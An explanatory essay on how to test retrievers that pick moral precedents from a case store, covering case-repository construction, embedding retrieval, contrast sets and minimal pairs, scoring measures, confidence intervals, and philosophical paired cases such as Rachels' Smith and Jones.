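# Contrast sets and moral minimal pairs for testing the retrieval of moral precedents

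## Stored moral cases and how a retriever finds them

Some proposals for aligning AI with human values give the system a case store, a collection of described situations, each with a recorded judgment, that serve as precedents. For each new situation, a retriever ranks the stored cases by estimated relevance, and a language model decides the new case after reading the top few. Contrast sets and moral minimal pairs test the retriever. A minimal pair is two almost identically worded cases that differ in one decisive detail, meaning a fact that changes the verdict when it alone is changed. A contrast set is a test item together with small edits of it made by experts, most of which change the correct answer. A full test also needs far analogies, which are cases that share little wording or subject matter but are decided by the same consideration. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published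 a benchmark that combines all three for a store of moral precedents, so the evidence on how well such retrieval works comes from related tasks.

### Why use cases

The main alternative to stored cases is a list of principles. In Constitutional AI, for example, developers write a short "constitution", a language model uses it to compare possible answers, and the results become training data. Caputo (2026) objects in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay first written in 2024, that a principle such as fairness has only the meaning the model absorbed from its training data, so it is hard to predict how the model will apply it to a new case. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart similarly argued that a statute written in ordinary language applies clearly to some cases and uncertainly to others, which judges settle one dispute at a time. A set of decided cases gives the word "fair" some specific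 content, which the people who chose the cases can inspect.

Another argument for using cases is political, since people who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular case. Caputo connects this to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized agreements", but concedes that a case-based model also relies on its own prior sense of fairness when it looks for the pattern in the precedents. The system will be as predictable as promised only if it retrieves the right precedents, because a case it doesn't retrieve can't constrain its decision.

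Some experimental evidence favours giving models cases rather than a detailed code. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models either a long safety code or a few simple rules with illustrative cases, and sent them harmful requests. All three models gave less harmful answers with the cases than with the code, both on plain requests and under two kinds of jailbreak attack. But the advantage was sometimes small, and under one of the attacks the two Llama models did even better with no added instructions. The researchers placed the cases directly in the prompt or the training data, so no retriever had to choose them.

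### How a case store comes about

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known procedure for building a store of cases, which the team tried out on legal advice. They began with 33 seed cases, many of them questions posted to a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company collects and sells user data, runs ads, and asks what the company's legal strategy should include.

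Twenty legal experts then met in six online workshops to discuss which type of AI response would be appropriate for the seed cases (such as a refusal, general advice, or a specific answer with facts) and which features of each case led them to that opinion. For the game company, they named, among other things, the states in which it operates, whether minors play the games, and whether the advertisers also collect data. Feng and colleagues call these features "key dimensions".

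GPT-4 next wrote new cases by varying a seed case along one dimension at a time. For the advertisers' data collection, it wrote three versions: the advertisers collect nothing, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. Finally, members of the public refined the new cases and rated five possible AI responses to each for appropriateness and potential harm.

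The recorded judgment here concerns what an AI should reply, whereas a store of moral precedents would record whether an act was permissible. The procedure carries over easily, but expanding a store this way fills it with near-copies that differ in exactly the details experts consider important. The stored case closest to a new one will therefore often have a near-copy with a different judgment. GPT-4 also reworded each version (the owner "runs" the company in one, "operates" it in the next, and is its "proprietor" in the third), so the versions differ in wording as well as in the fact being varied.

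Feng and colleagues describe how to assemble the repository but don't specify how to look up cases in it. They expect that some new queries will have no close precedent, and propose adding those to the repository as new cases. Two members of the team also developed Case Law Grounding, a method for deciding new cases from retrieved past decisions.

A related proposal stores values instead of verdicts. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about what an AI should attend to when answering difficult questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. They turned the answers into a "moral graph" of 85 values, in which a link from one value to another means that participants thought the second wiser in a given context. Each context is a short text, such as "When advising someone in distress".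 In their demonstration, GPT-4 generates a context from the conversation so far, matches it against those in the graph, and answers in line with the values attached to the best match.

That is also retrieval, with a much shorter key. A short key suits the purpose because one value should cover many conversations. But a context string has room for very few facts, and any fact it omits cannot affect which value is retrieved.

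### A nurse, a diary and a flatmate

A small invented store makes the difficulty concrete. It holds three cases:

- **S1.** A nurse reads a patient's diary because she fears that the patient will attempt suicide that night. Judgment: permissible.
- **S2.** The same nurse reads the same diary out of curiosity. Judgment: wrong.
- **S3.** A flatmate reads a friend's messages aloud with the friend's permission. Judgment: permissible.

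Two new cases arrive as queries:

- **Q1.** A flatmate reads a friend's messages because she fears that the friend will attempt suicide that night.
- **Q2.** The same flatmate reads them out of curiosity.

S1 and S2 form a minimal pair, and so do Q1 and Q2. S1 is the right precedent for Q1 because the judgment in both depends on the intrusion being meant to prevent a death. S2 is the right precedent for Q2. S3 shares the flat, the friend and the messages with both queries, but its judgment depends on permission, which is absent from both.

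The motive takes up only a few words of each case, but changes this small do affect people's judgments. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made minimal edits to moral dilemmas and surveyed 132 people on 20 of them. Replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member, made respondents about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking act. This average shift in opinion is a weaker effect than a reversed verdict, and the diary pair is one of the clearer cases.

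### From text to a ranked list

The lookup begins with writing the case down. "A nurse reads a patient's diary" is a fair summary of both S1 and S2, but it omits the motive, which no later stage can restore.

An embedding model then turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The system does this in advance for every stored case and keeps the results in an index. When a query arrives, the same model embeds it and the system compares the two lists, usually by cosine similarity. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, give the formula for a query Q and a document D:

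sim(Q, D) = (Q · D) / (|Q| × |D|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out the lengths of the two lists so that only their direction counts. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, the maximum. The system sorts the stored cases by this score and returns the best k, where k might be three or ten.

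A toy version with four numbers per case shows what can go wrong. Let the first stand for "someone reads another person's private words", the second for a hospital setting, the third for a shared flat, and the fourth for the motive, positive for preventing a death and negative for curiosity. Then S1 could be (2, 2, 0, 1) and S2 (2, 2, 0, −1), with S3 at (2, 0, 2, 0), Q1 at (2, 0, 2, 1) and Q2 at (2, 0, 2, −1). The cosine similarities are:

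| Query | S1 (nurse, fears suicide) | S2 (nurse, curious) | S3 (flatmate, permission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (flatmate, fears suicide) | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Q2 (flatmate, curious) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

This retriever orders S1 and S2 correctly for both queries but puts S3 first each time, because the flat counts for more than the motive. Adding a separate number of size 1 for S3's permission only lowers S3's score to 0.89. If the motive shrinks from 1 to 0.2, S1 and S2 nearly tie on Q1, at 0.50 and 0.49. In the original version, S1 would overtake S3 on Q1 only if the motive grew beyond about 2.6, more than the weight of the place where the story happens.

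Real embeddings often have 768 or more numbers, nobody assigns a meaning to each, and a good model may well represent motive strongly. But the arithmetic is the same. Cosine similarity adds up everything two texts have in common, without treating the morally important features separately.

### Three kinds of retrieval model

The procedure above uses a bi-encoder, a model that embeds the two texts separately. It is fast because it embeds the stored cases before any query arrives, but this means it must compress S1 into one list of numbers that can't be tailored to the query. The same embedding has to work for questions about suicide risk, hospital record-keeping and diaries. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which presents a family of retrieval models for page images, describes this single-vector bottleneck as a limit on how well bi-encoders capture fine-grained cues.

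A cross-encoder reads the query and one stored case as a single text and scores the pair. Every word of Q1 can then affect how the model processes every word of S1, so "because she fears" in Q1 can directly affect how it processes the same phrase in S1. Xu and colleagues report that this gives the best ranking quality. It also takes a lot of computation, because nothing can be computed in advance and the model has to run once for every stored case.

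Late-interaction models fall between these two. The best known, ColBERT, stores a separate embedding for every token (a word or piece of a word). To score a stored case, it finds the most similar token in the case for each token in the query, then adds up those similarities. The word "suicide" in Q1 therefore has a strong match in S1 and none in S2, which should help to separate the pair. But that match is one term in a sum, and "flatmate", "friend" and "messages" all have perfect matches in S3. The index is also much larger, since every token needs its own entry.

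Large systems usually combine the types. A fast first stage, either a bi-encoder or a keyword-based formula such as BM25, picks out a few hundred candidates or more, and a cross-encoder reranks them. With moral cases, the reranker may be able to identify S1 as the right precedent for Q1, but it never receives S1 if the first stage has filled the list with stories about flatmates and phones. This problem doesn't show up in a store of three cases, but it would in a store of a hundred thousand.

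### Two ways to fail

A retriever can make two errors on the example. It can fail to distinguish S1 from S2, so Q1 returns the curious nurse about as often as the frightened one. It can also rank S3 above both, because S3 resembles the queries in setting and wording. Fixing one error does not fix the other, as the retriever in the table shows. It always distinguishes S1 from S2 but still returns S3 every time.

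The preference for S3 is the harder of the two to notice. Retrieving S3 for Q1 gives the verdict "permissible", which is correct, but for reasons unrelated to permission. Retrieving it for Q2 gives the same verdict, which is wrong. Someone who checked only whether the verdict for Q1 was right would pass this retriever.

If the retriever confuses S1 with S2, raising k would bring both back, but the language model that makes the decision would then have to tell them apart. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on refund, warranty and claim requests, each shown with three near-copies and their recorded decisions. Switching those decisions from "deny" to "approve", with the facts unchanged, raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39 percentage points. Three other models also moved toward the recorded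 decisions, and the team detected no such effect in the remaining three.

The facts of the near-copies had the opposite effect from their decisions. With the decisions hidden, all six Claude and GPT models approved a request less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak beside a stronger one. The two effects partly cancelled in DeepSeek, which approved 40% of requests next to correctly decided approvals, 32% next to correctly decided denials, and 52% with no precedents.

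Retrieving the wrong case from a minimal pair, with its own correct verdict attached, may do less damage than retrieving a mislabelled case. But among the larger models, agreement with human annotators fell by 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 points for GPT-6.1 Sol when a keyword search supplied correctly labelled cases from a store, compared with no precedents. Yao and colleagues chose requests that were close calls and always supplied a written policy as the authority. A model deciding moral cases without such a policy might rely more on precedents, but nobody seems to have measured this.

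### Why ordinary benchmarks miss both errors

The standard tests of retrievers, such as the collections BEIR and MTEB, consist largely of factual questions and passages that answer them. The relevant passage usually shares words or meaning with the question, and most other passages are about something else, so a retriever that matches by subject does well. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) showed how far scores can fall when finding the right document takes some reasoning. On its 1,384 queries of this kind, the model that then led the MTEB ranking scored 18.3 on nDCG@10, a measure out of 100 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten. The same model scored 59.0 on the standard retrieval tasks. Retrieval models have changed since 2024, but *QReason* (2026), which presents a reranking method, still describes surface or semantic similarity as often sufficient on conventional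 benchmarks.

Newer benchmarks add hard negatives, documents that look relevant but do not meet the need behind the query. For BRIGHT, annotators searched Google for pages that were on the same topic as the question but did not help with it. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) builds its extended benchmark on that part of BRIGHT. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026), on finding useful ideas in other scientific fields, uses 150 hard negatives per query so that a retriever cannot succeed through topical similarity alone.

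These benchmarks test for something like the preference for S3. Parts of BRIGHT come closest, because the right document there is a solved problem that uses the same theorem as the query, often in a completely different setting, much as S1 has the same rationale as Q1 in a different building. The benchmarks are far less likely to reveal that a retriever confuses S1 with S2. A document usually counts as relevant if it helps with the question. Both nurse cases help with Q1, so an annotator could reasonably mark both as correct, and swapping them would then not change the retriever's score. Even if the annotator accepted only S1, the benchmark would reveal the error only by luck, because these benchmarks do not systematically include Q2 as well. A retriever that ranks the frightened nurse above the curious one for every query about private messages gets full marks on Q1.

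## Contrast sets and how to score a retriever on them

Adding Q2 to the benchmark would expose this retriever, since the order that is right for Q1 is wrong for Q2. Language researchers had already found the same weakness in tests of classifiers. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, introduced contrast sets as a general remedy. A model has to get the original item and all its edits right. The idea of a minimal difference is much older. Linguists call "bat" and "pat" a minimal pair because the two words differ in a single sound, which shows that the difference between those sounds matters in English. Gardner and colleagues explained why ordinary test sets need such items and added a score for the whole group of edits.

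### Gaps in the test data

People who write examples for a dataset have habits, and because researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test data, the same habits end up in both. In SNLI, for example, a model has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the entailment examples. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about numbers, 2 is the most frequent answer to questions that begin "How many". Gardner and colleagues call such patterns systematic gaps. A model can learn these patterns instead of the skill and still score well, because the test contains almost no examples where they give the wrong answer.

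A collection of moral cases could easily have a gap of this kind. If the nurses in it nearly always act out of concern and the flatmates nearly always pry, a retriever that matches occupations will look as if it matches motives. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models how such gaps arise. In the model, a writer thinks up examples in which some feature is unrelated to the label, but discards, with probability r, each example that pairs the feature with an unexpected label. The expected label then accompanies the feature in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples. If case writers threw out half of their drafts about badly behaved nurses, 67% of the nurse cases would be permissible instead of 50%. Collecting more cases from the same writers would not help, since the new cases would have the same bias.

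### The definition, and how experts make the edits

Filling every gap in a dataset is hopeless, so Gardner and colleagues examine small neighbourhoods instead. Take a test item x, the pivot, and some measure d of the distance between two inputs. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all inputs within a small distance ε of x, each with its correct label:

{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, usually one in which the label y′ differs from the label of x. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it labels every member correctly. For a whole dataset, contrast consistency is the share of sets on which the model manages this, with the original item included. (The word "boundary" is slightly misleading, since the definition covers the whole neighbourhood and not only the line that divides it.)

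The definition leaves d open, and no formula for it works well on ordinary text. Replacing "diary" with "notebook" in the nurse's story changes nothing of moral interest, but changing a different word could reverse the verdict. Gardner and colleagues therefore rely on experts, preferably the people who built the dataset. The experts list the phenomena the dataset should cover, then draw pivots from the test set and edit them by hand. Most edits took one to three minutes each, so a thousand would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. Edits to parsed sentences took about 15 minutes each.

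The experts do not look at any model's answers while they edit, because their edits would drift toward that model's weaknesses. If an editor watched one embedding model's scores while rewriting the diary case, the resulting pairs would be unusually hard for that model, and comparing it with other models would be unfair to it. Editing without consulting a model is one way contrast sets differ from adversarial examples. Another is that an adversarial edit changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

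### What contrast sets revealed

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. All ten models did worse on the edited items. Performance fell most on DROP, where the F1 score, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers, went from 79.9 to 54.2. Consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model answered every item correctly, was only 39% on DROP. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell less, from 93.8% to 84.2%, and consistency was 77.8%.

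To check whether the edits were harder or less clear than the originals, the researchers took the tests themselves on four of the datasets, each avoiding items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the quality of the edits explains only a small part of the models' losses.

The result for sentence parsing is the closest to the retrieval problem. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs, although it scored 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark. Since there were only two reasonable attachments, this low score means the parser almost always chose the same one whatever came after "with". A retriever fails in the same way if it ranks the frightened nurse above the curious one whatever the motive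 in the query.

Better models have narrowed these gaps but not closed them. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, scored 84.3 on the original DROP questions but got all versions right in only 53.5% of the contrast sets. Much stronger models released since then would probably do better.

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that a failure proves the model has the local boundary wrong, but a pass can't prove it has the boundary right, because nobody can label every input near the pivot. A retriever might separate the frightened nurse from the curious one and still miss the difference if the nurse had a court order, or if the patient had asked her to read the diary. Consistency on a contrast set is therefore an upper bound on how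 well a model handles inputs near the pivot.

### From labels to orderings

An edit that changes an input's correct label should change a classifier's output. A retriever ranks stored cases instead of assigning labels, so an edit should change their order.

A test item for a retriever therefore needs queries, stored cases, and the expected order of the cases for each query. For the diary and messages cases, S1 should rank above S2 for Q1, and S2 above S1 for Q2. A control edit, such as having the flatmate read the messages on a tablet instead of a phone, doesn't change the verdict and so shouldn't change the order. Without control edits, it would be hard to tell whether a retriever was responding to the motive or to any change of wording.

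Both the queries and the stored cases have to vary, as both the images and the captions do in the benchmark *Winoground* (2022). Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and the model must match each caption to its image.

### Triplet accuracy and paired accuracy

The simplest measure is triplet accuracy, the share of triplets in which the retriever scores the right case above the wrong one. Each triplet consists of a query, the right case and the wrong case. The diary example contains two triplets, one for each query.

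Paired accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of pairs for which the retriever ranks the right case first for both queries. Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) used it in *NevIR* to test retrieval of documents that differ by a negation, after noticing that models tended to rank the same document first for both queries.

Paired accuracy, the stricter measure, distinguishes two baselines that both score 50% on triplet accuracy. A retriever that flips a coin for each query has a 50% chance of ordering the cases correctly for Q1 and an independent 50% chance for Q2, so its paired accuracy is 25%. A retriever that ignores the edit to the query returns the same order for Q1 and Q2. That order is right for one query and wrong for the other, so its paired accuracy is 0%.

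A retriever could also ignore the edit to the stored cases, so that S1 and S2 tie. It then gets 0% if the right case must score strictly higher, or if the system returns tied cases in a fixed order, and 25% on average if the system breaks ties at random. Exact ties are rare with real embeddings, but whoever runs the test should decide in advance how to handle them.

It's tempting to read any paired accuracy below 25% as worse than guessing. That would be a mistake, because a retriever can respond to the motive and still have a strong general lean toward one of the two cases. Let P be the share of pairs with both queries right and W the share with both wrong. The remaining pairs have one right and one wrong, which gives:

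triplet accuracy = 1/2 + (P − W)/2

A retriever with P = 20% and W = 4% has a triplet accuracy of 58%. It responds to the motive, but in most pairs the response is too weak to overcome the lean. A retriever with P = 10% and W = 10% has a triplet accuracy of 50%, which is no evidence that it responds to the motive. Reporting P, W and the remainder takes no extra effort and distinguishes these cases.

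*Winoground* has a still stricter measure, the group score, which also requires each case to score higher with its own query than with the other query. All four comparisons are correct only if the two correct matches have the two highest of the four scores. Of the 24 ways to order four scores, 4 satisfy this, so the chance level is 1/6, as *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) also reports. The extra comparisons are less relevant for a case store, because a lookup compares stored cases for one query and never compares queries for one stored case.

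Larger contrast sets lower the chance level further. With three queries and three stored cases, a retriever that guesses has a (1/3)³, or about 4%, chance of ranking the right case first for all three queries. Scores from sets of different sizes therefore shouldn't be averaged together.

### The diary example in numbers

Suppose an embedding model produces these invented similarities:

| Query | S1 (nurse, fears suicide) | S2 (nurse, curious) | S3 (flatmate, permission) |
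|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (flatmate, fears suicide) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Q2 (flatmate, curious) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Among the nurse cases, the retriever gets the order right for Q1, with scores of 0.62 and 0.60. For Q2, it wrongly ranks S1 (0.61) above S2 (0.58). Triplet accuracy is therefore one out of two, and paired accuracy is zero.

A single number can show whether the model responds to the motive at all. The interaction adds up the scores of the two correct matches and subtracts the scores of the two incorrect ones:

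(0.62 + 0.58) − (0.60 + 0.61) = 1.20 − 1.21 = −0.01

The subtraction cancels anything that raises a case's score equally for both queries. For example, S1 might score well with every query about private messages, perhaps because its text is longer or more typical of such stories. That advantage raises s(Q1,S1), which is added, and s(Q2,S1), which is subtracted, by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises a query's score equally for both cases. The result reflects only the part of the similarity that depends on which query is paired with which case.

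S1 leads S2 by 0.02 for Q1 and by 0.03 for Q2, so changing the motive in the query from fear to curiosity moves the scores slightly in the wrong direction. This would suggest that a general lean toward S1 is not the model's only problem, but a difference of 0.01 on one pair is far too small to support a conclusion. A real test would average the interaction over many pairs.

Every pair that passes has a positive interaction, because the interaction is the sum of the right case's leads over the wrong case for the two queries, and both leads are positive when a pair passes. A pair with a positive interaction can still fail, however. If s(Q2,S2) were 0.60 instead of 0.58, the interaction would be +0.01, but the pair would fail because S1 would still score higher than S2 for Q2.

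For a bi-encoder, the interaction has a geometric meaning. If the embeddings all have length 1, cosine similarity is just the dot product, and the interaction equals

(Q1 − Q2) · (S1 − S2)

where each letter now stands for an embedding. The first bracket is the shift that the change of motive produces in the flat, and the second is the shift it produces in the hospital. The interaction is positive when the two shifts point in broadly the same direction, that is, when the model represents the motive in a way that carries over from one setting to the other. The toy retriever with four numbers per case has an interaction of 0.44 and passes the pair easily.

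Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the sign of the interaction measures a model's ability better than the group score does. SigLIP-B16, a model that compares images with captions, scored 10.25% on Winoground by the group score and 67% by the sign of the interaction. Some of that increase comes from the higher chance level, which is 1/2 instead of 1/6, but the score also rose from below chance to well above it.

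Their argument applies only partly to retrievers. Matching two captions with two images is easier for someone who knows that each caption belongs to a different image. A retriever doesn't have this information, because Q1 arrives alone and the system has to rank the stored cases without seeing Q2. The interaction is a good test of whether an embedding contains the motive, and may suggest that an easy repair is possible. Paired accuracy is closer to what users would experience.

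The size of the gap between the two scores in a pair is also worth recording. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval with negated text, subtracts a document's score from the score of its edited version. With two embedding models, the median gap was close to zero, and the original outscored the edit in only 49% to 61% of pairs, depending on the model and the size of the edit. Rewording a sentence can change the sign of a gap this small. Gaps can be compared only within one retriever, because a keyword formula and a cosine similarity use different scales.

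None of these measures takes S3 into account. S3, the case of the flatmate with permission, scores 0.80 with either query, so a system that retrieves only the top case gets it both times. Reversing the order of S1 and S2 for Q2 would bring paired accuracy to 100%, but the system would still retrieve S3 for both queries. To overtake S3 on Q1, S1 would have to gain more than 0.18, which is nine times its lead over S2.

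### AUROC within groups

A real store may hold several right and several wrong precedents for one query, and the usual measure is then AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right case scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect retriever gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5. With one right and one wrong case per query, AUROC differs from triplet accuracy only in how it treats ties.

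Comparisons should stay within a group of related cases. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tests whether a scorer can distinguish passages that answer a question from similar passages that don't. It compares only records built from the same example, because a scorer can do well when unrelated groups are pooled even if it fails within every group.

Pooling cases across queries can badly mislead. Suppose a query about hospitals has nine right cases that score 0.80 and one wrong case that scores 0.82, while a query about shared flats has one right case at 0.40 and nine wrong ones at 0.42. Within each query, every wrong case scores higher than every right one, so the AUROC within groups is 0. Pooling gives ten right and ten wrong cases, or 100 comparisons. The right case scores higher in 81 of them, all between a right hospital case and a wrong flat case, so the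 pooled AUROC is 0.81. This happens only because the hospital query has higher similarities in general and more right cases.

### The rank of the right case in a full store

The failure caused by S3 shows up only when the retriever has to search the whole store. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) defines the standard measures for this, which all depend on where the relevant documents rank. Success@k is the share of queries with at least one right case among the first k. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the rank of the first right case. Where a query has several right cases, recall@k is the share of them that appear in the first k, and mean average precision takes all their positions into account.

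In the example, S1 ranks second for Q1 and S2 ranks third for Q2, so Success@1 is 0%, Success@2 is 50%, and the mean reciprocal rank is (1/2 + 1/3)/2, or 0.42. The chance level depends on the size of the store. If each query has one right answer, a retriever that guessed would rank it first a third of the time here, but on average only once in 100,000 queries in a store of 100,000 cases.

The best direct evidence gives no sign that results on pairs predict results on the full store. Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, tested six models that match images with captions. One of their benchmarks, SVO-Probes, contrasts the right image for a caption with an image in which the subject, verb or object is different. A model passed a query if it scored the right match above all such handmade alternatives. The model then searched the full collection, and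 human judges checked the top result. Depending on the model and the direction of the search, the top result was correct for 52% to 91% of the queries it passed and 53% to 86% of those it failed. Each model failed only 14 to 35 queries, so the study could have missed a moderate association.

The handmade alternatives were also easier to reject than the wrong results that other models retrieved for the same query. On a second benchmark, SugarCrepe, the handmade alternatives were harder to reject. Each set of pairs therefore has to be tested to see how its difficulty compares with that of real retrieval, and nobody has done that for moral cases. The likely equivalent of the retrieved mistakes is S3, a case that the search returns for Q1 even though no editor wrote it as a partner for Q1.

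Full-store scores have their own weakness, missing labels. Among the queries that Beňová and colleagues examined, the top result was correct for only 6% to 21% by the original SVO-Probes labels, but for 54% to 90% by human judgment, because the collection contained many suitable images that nobody had linked to the caption. A large case store will also contain good precedents for Q1 besides S1. Beňová and colleagues collected the top ten results from several retrievers and had people judge all of them, which should also work for a case store.

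van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, raise two related objections to paired accuracy. In the original NevIR experiments it did not seem to correlate with nDCG@5, which measures the ranking of the first five results. The benchmark also had no baseline for how well a model handles that kind of text in general, so a low score could come from unfamiliar material and not from the negation. A moral test could include such a baseline cheaply, by checking that S1 also beats a plainly irrelevant case, such as one about a stolen bicycle. A retriever that fails this has a problem more basic than confusing motives.

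### How many pairs a test needs

Moral pairs take longer to prepare than edits to film reviews because several people have to agree on the verdicts, so a first test might have about 100 pairs. If a retriever passes 40 of them, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 50%, which excludes the 25% expected from coin flips. If it passes 30, the interval is 22% to 40%, and guessing could still explain the result. Halving the width takes about four times as many pairs. With 160 passes out of 400, the interval is 35% to 45%.

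Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson formula or a Bayesian interval over the more familiar method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. In their simulations with 100 items, the familiar method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails for scores near 0% or 100%, and scores near 0% are realistic for paired accuracy. If a retriever passes none of 20 pairs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 0%, while the Wilson interval extends to 16%.

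All of these intervals assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs edited from the same story are not, because a model that represents the diary story badly will tend to fail on every version of it. Suppose the 100 pairs come from 25 original stories with four edited pairs each. With m pairs per story and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 2.5, so the 100 pairs carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval around 40% widens to between 26% and 55%. If all four pairs always passed or failed together, there would be only 25 independent observations, and the interval would run from 23% to 59% and no longer exclude a coin flip.

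Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the standard error of a language model's score on DROP, where many questions share a passage. It is 0.44 points if the questions are treated as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages.

A common way to allow for the grouping is a cluster bootstrap. It draws 25 stories at random from the original 25, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then takes every pair from each drawn story, calculates paired accuracy, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Chen and colleagues use 2,000 draws of complete groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to paraphrases of one question, and the software library *evalci* (2026) has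 a function for it.

The edits of a story must stay together because the choice of stories is a source of error. If the computer drew single pairs instead, almost every sample would include some version of the diary story, and the interval would not reflect how much the score depends on the choice of that story. Query pairs that share the stored cases S1 and S2 belong in one cluster for the same reason.

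Resampling doesn't fully solve the problem when there are few stories. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples, and that Miller's clustered standard errors also perform poorly there. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave accurate intervals at every sample size they tried. A test designer with a fixed budget is therefore usually better off with 50 stories of two pairs each than with 25 stories of four.

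Very small tests can produce very uncertain scores. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) used ten original texts per task to check whether cosine similarity separates faithful rewordings of an instruction from ones that violate it. On closely worded variants, one embedding model had an AUROC of 0.32 with an interval of 0.09 to 0.57, so it could be getting the distinction almost entirely backwards or doing slightly better than chance.

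Two retrievers can be compared more precisely on the same pairs, because some pairs are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose retriever A passes 46 of 100 independent pairs and retriever B passes 38. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference of 8 points has a margin of error of about 14 points. But suppose the retrievers disagree on only 20 pairs, of which A passes 14 and B passes 6. Calculating the difference pair by pair, as Miller recommends, reduces the margin to about 9 points, which is still larger than the difference, so 100 pairs are not quite enough to show that A is better.

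## Deciding which details are morally decisive

All the scores in the previous section depend on treating S1, the frightened nurse, as the right precedent for Q1 and S2, the curious nurse, as the right one for Q2. That is a moral claim, and it holds only if the motive changes the verdict and the move from a hospital to a shared flat doesn't. Philosophers have tested such claims for decades by comparing two cases that differ in one respect, and their disputes about the method show how much an answer key can safely contain.

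### Smith and Jones

The best-known pair comes from Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*. The American Medical Association had declared in 1973 that doctors may sometimes stop treatment and let a patient die, but may never kill one. Rachels thought this doctrine depended on the belief that killing is in itself worse than letting die. To test the belief, he invented two men who would each inherit money if a six-year-old cousin died. Smith drowns the boy in his bath. Jones enters the bathroom with the same plan, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy's head back under, but the boy drowns without his help.

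The two men have the same motive and aim, so only the difference between killing and letting die could justify different verdicts. Rachels finds no moral difference between what they did. If letting die were less bad in itself than killing, Jones could defend himself by saying that he only stood and watched, but Rachels thinks this would be no defence at all.

Rachels also explains why people think killing is worse than letting die. Most of the killings they hear about are murders, while the cases of letting die mostly involve doctors acting humanely. People then attribute to the act a moral difference that comes from the motive. Gardner and colleagues found the same kind of gap in datasets. The remedy in both cases is a contrasting pair, which here holds the motive fixed.

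In a retrieval test, the bathtub pair would be a control edit, not a minimal pair like the diary cases. Both kinds of pair require the two cases to be alike in every other respect, which is hard to achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Scott Hill objected in 2018 that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him. Hill judges this man worse than Smith or Jones and concludes that killing is worse than letting die.

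So a change to the act also changed the options, although Rachels never mentioned options. Changing the motive in the diary pair could have similar side effects. Readers may assume that the frightened nurse will tell a doctor what she reads and that the curious one will tell her friends. Their verdicts would then depend partly on events that are not in the text.

The verdict can also be too coarse to reveal a difference. Trammell objects that Smith and Jones are both so malicious that readers may not notice a smaller difference between them (mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Frances Kamm tries to reveal such a difference by asking what we may do to each man if it would bring the child back to life. She thinks we may then kill Smith but not Jones.

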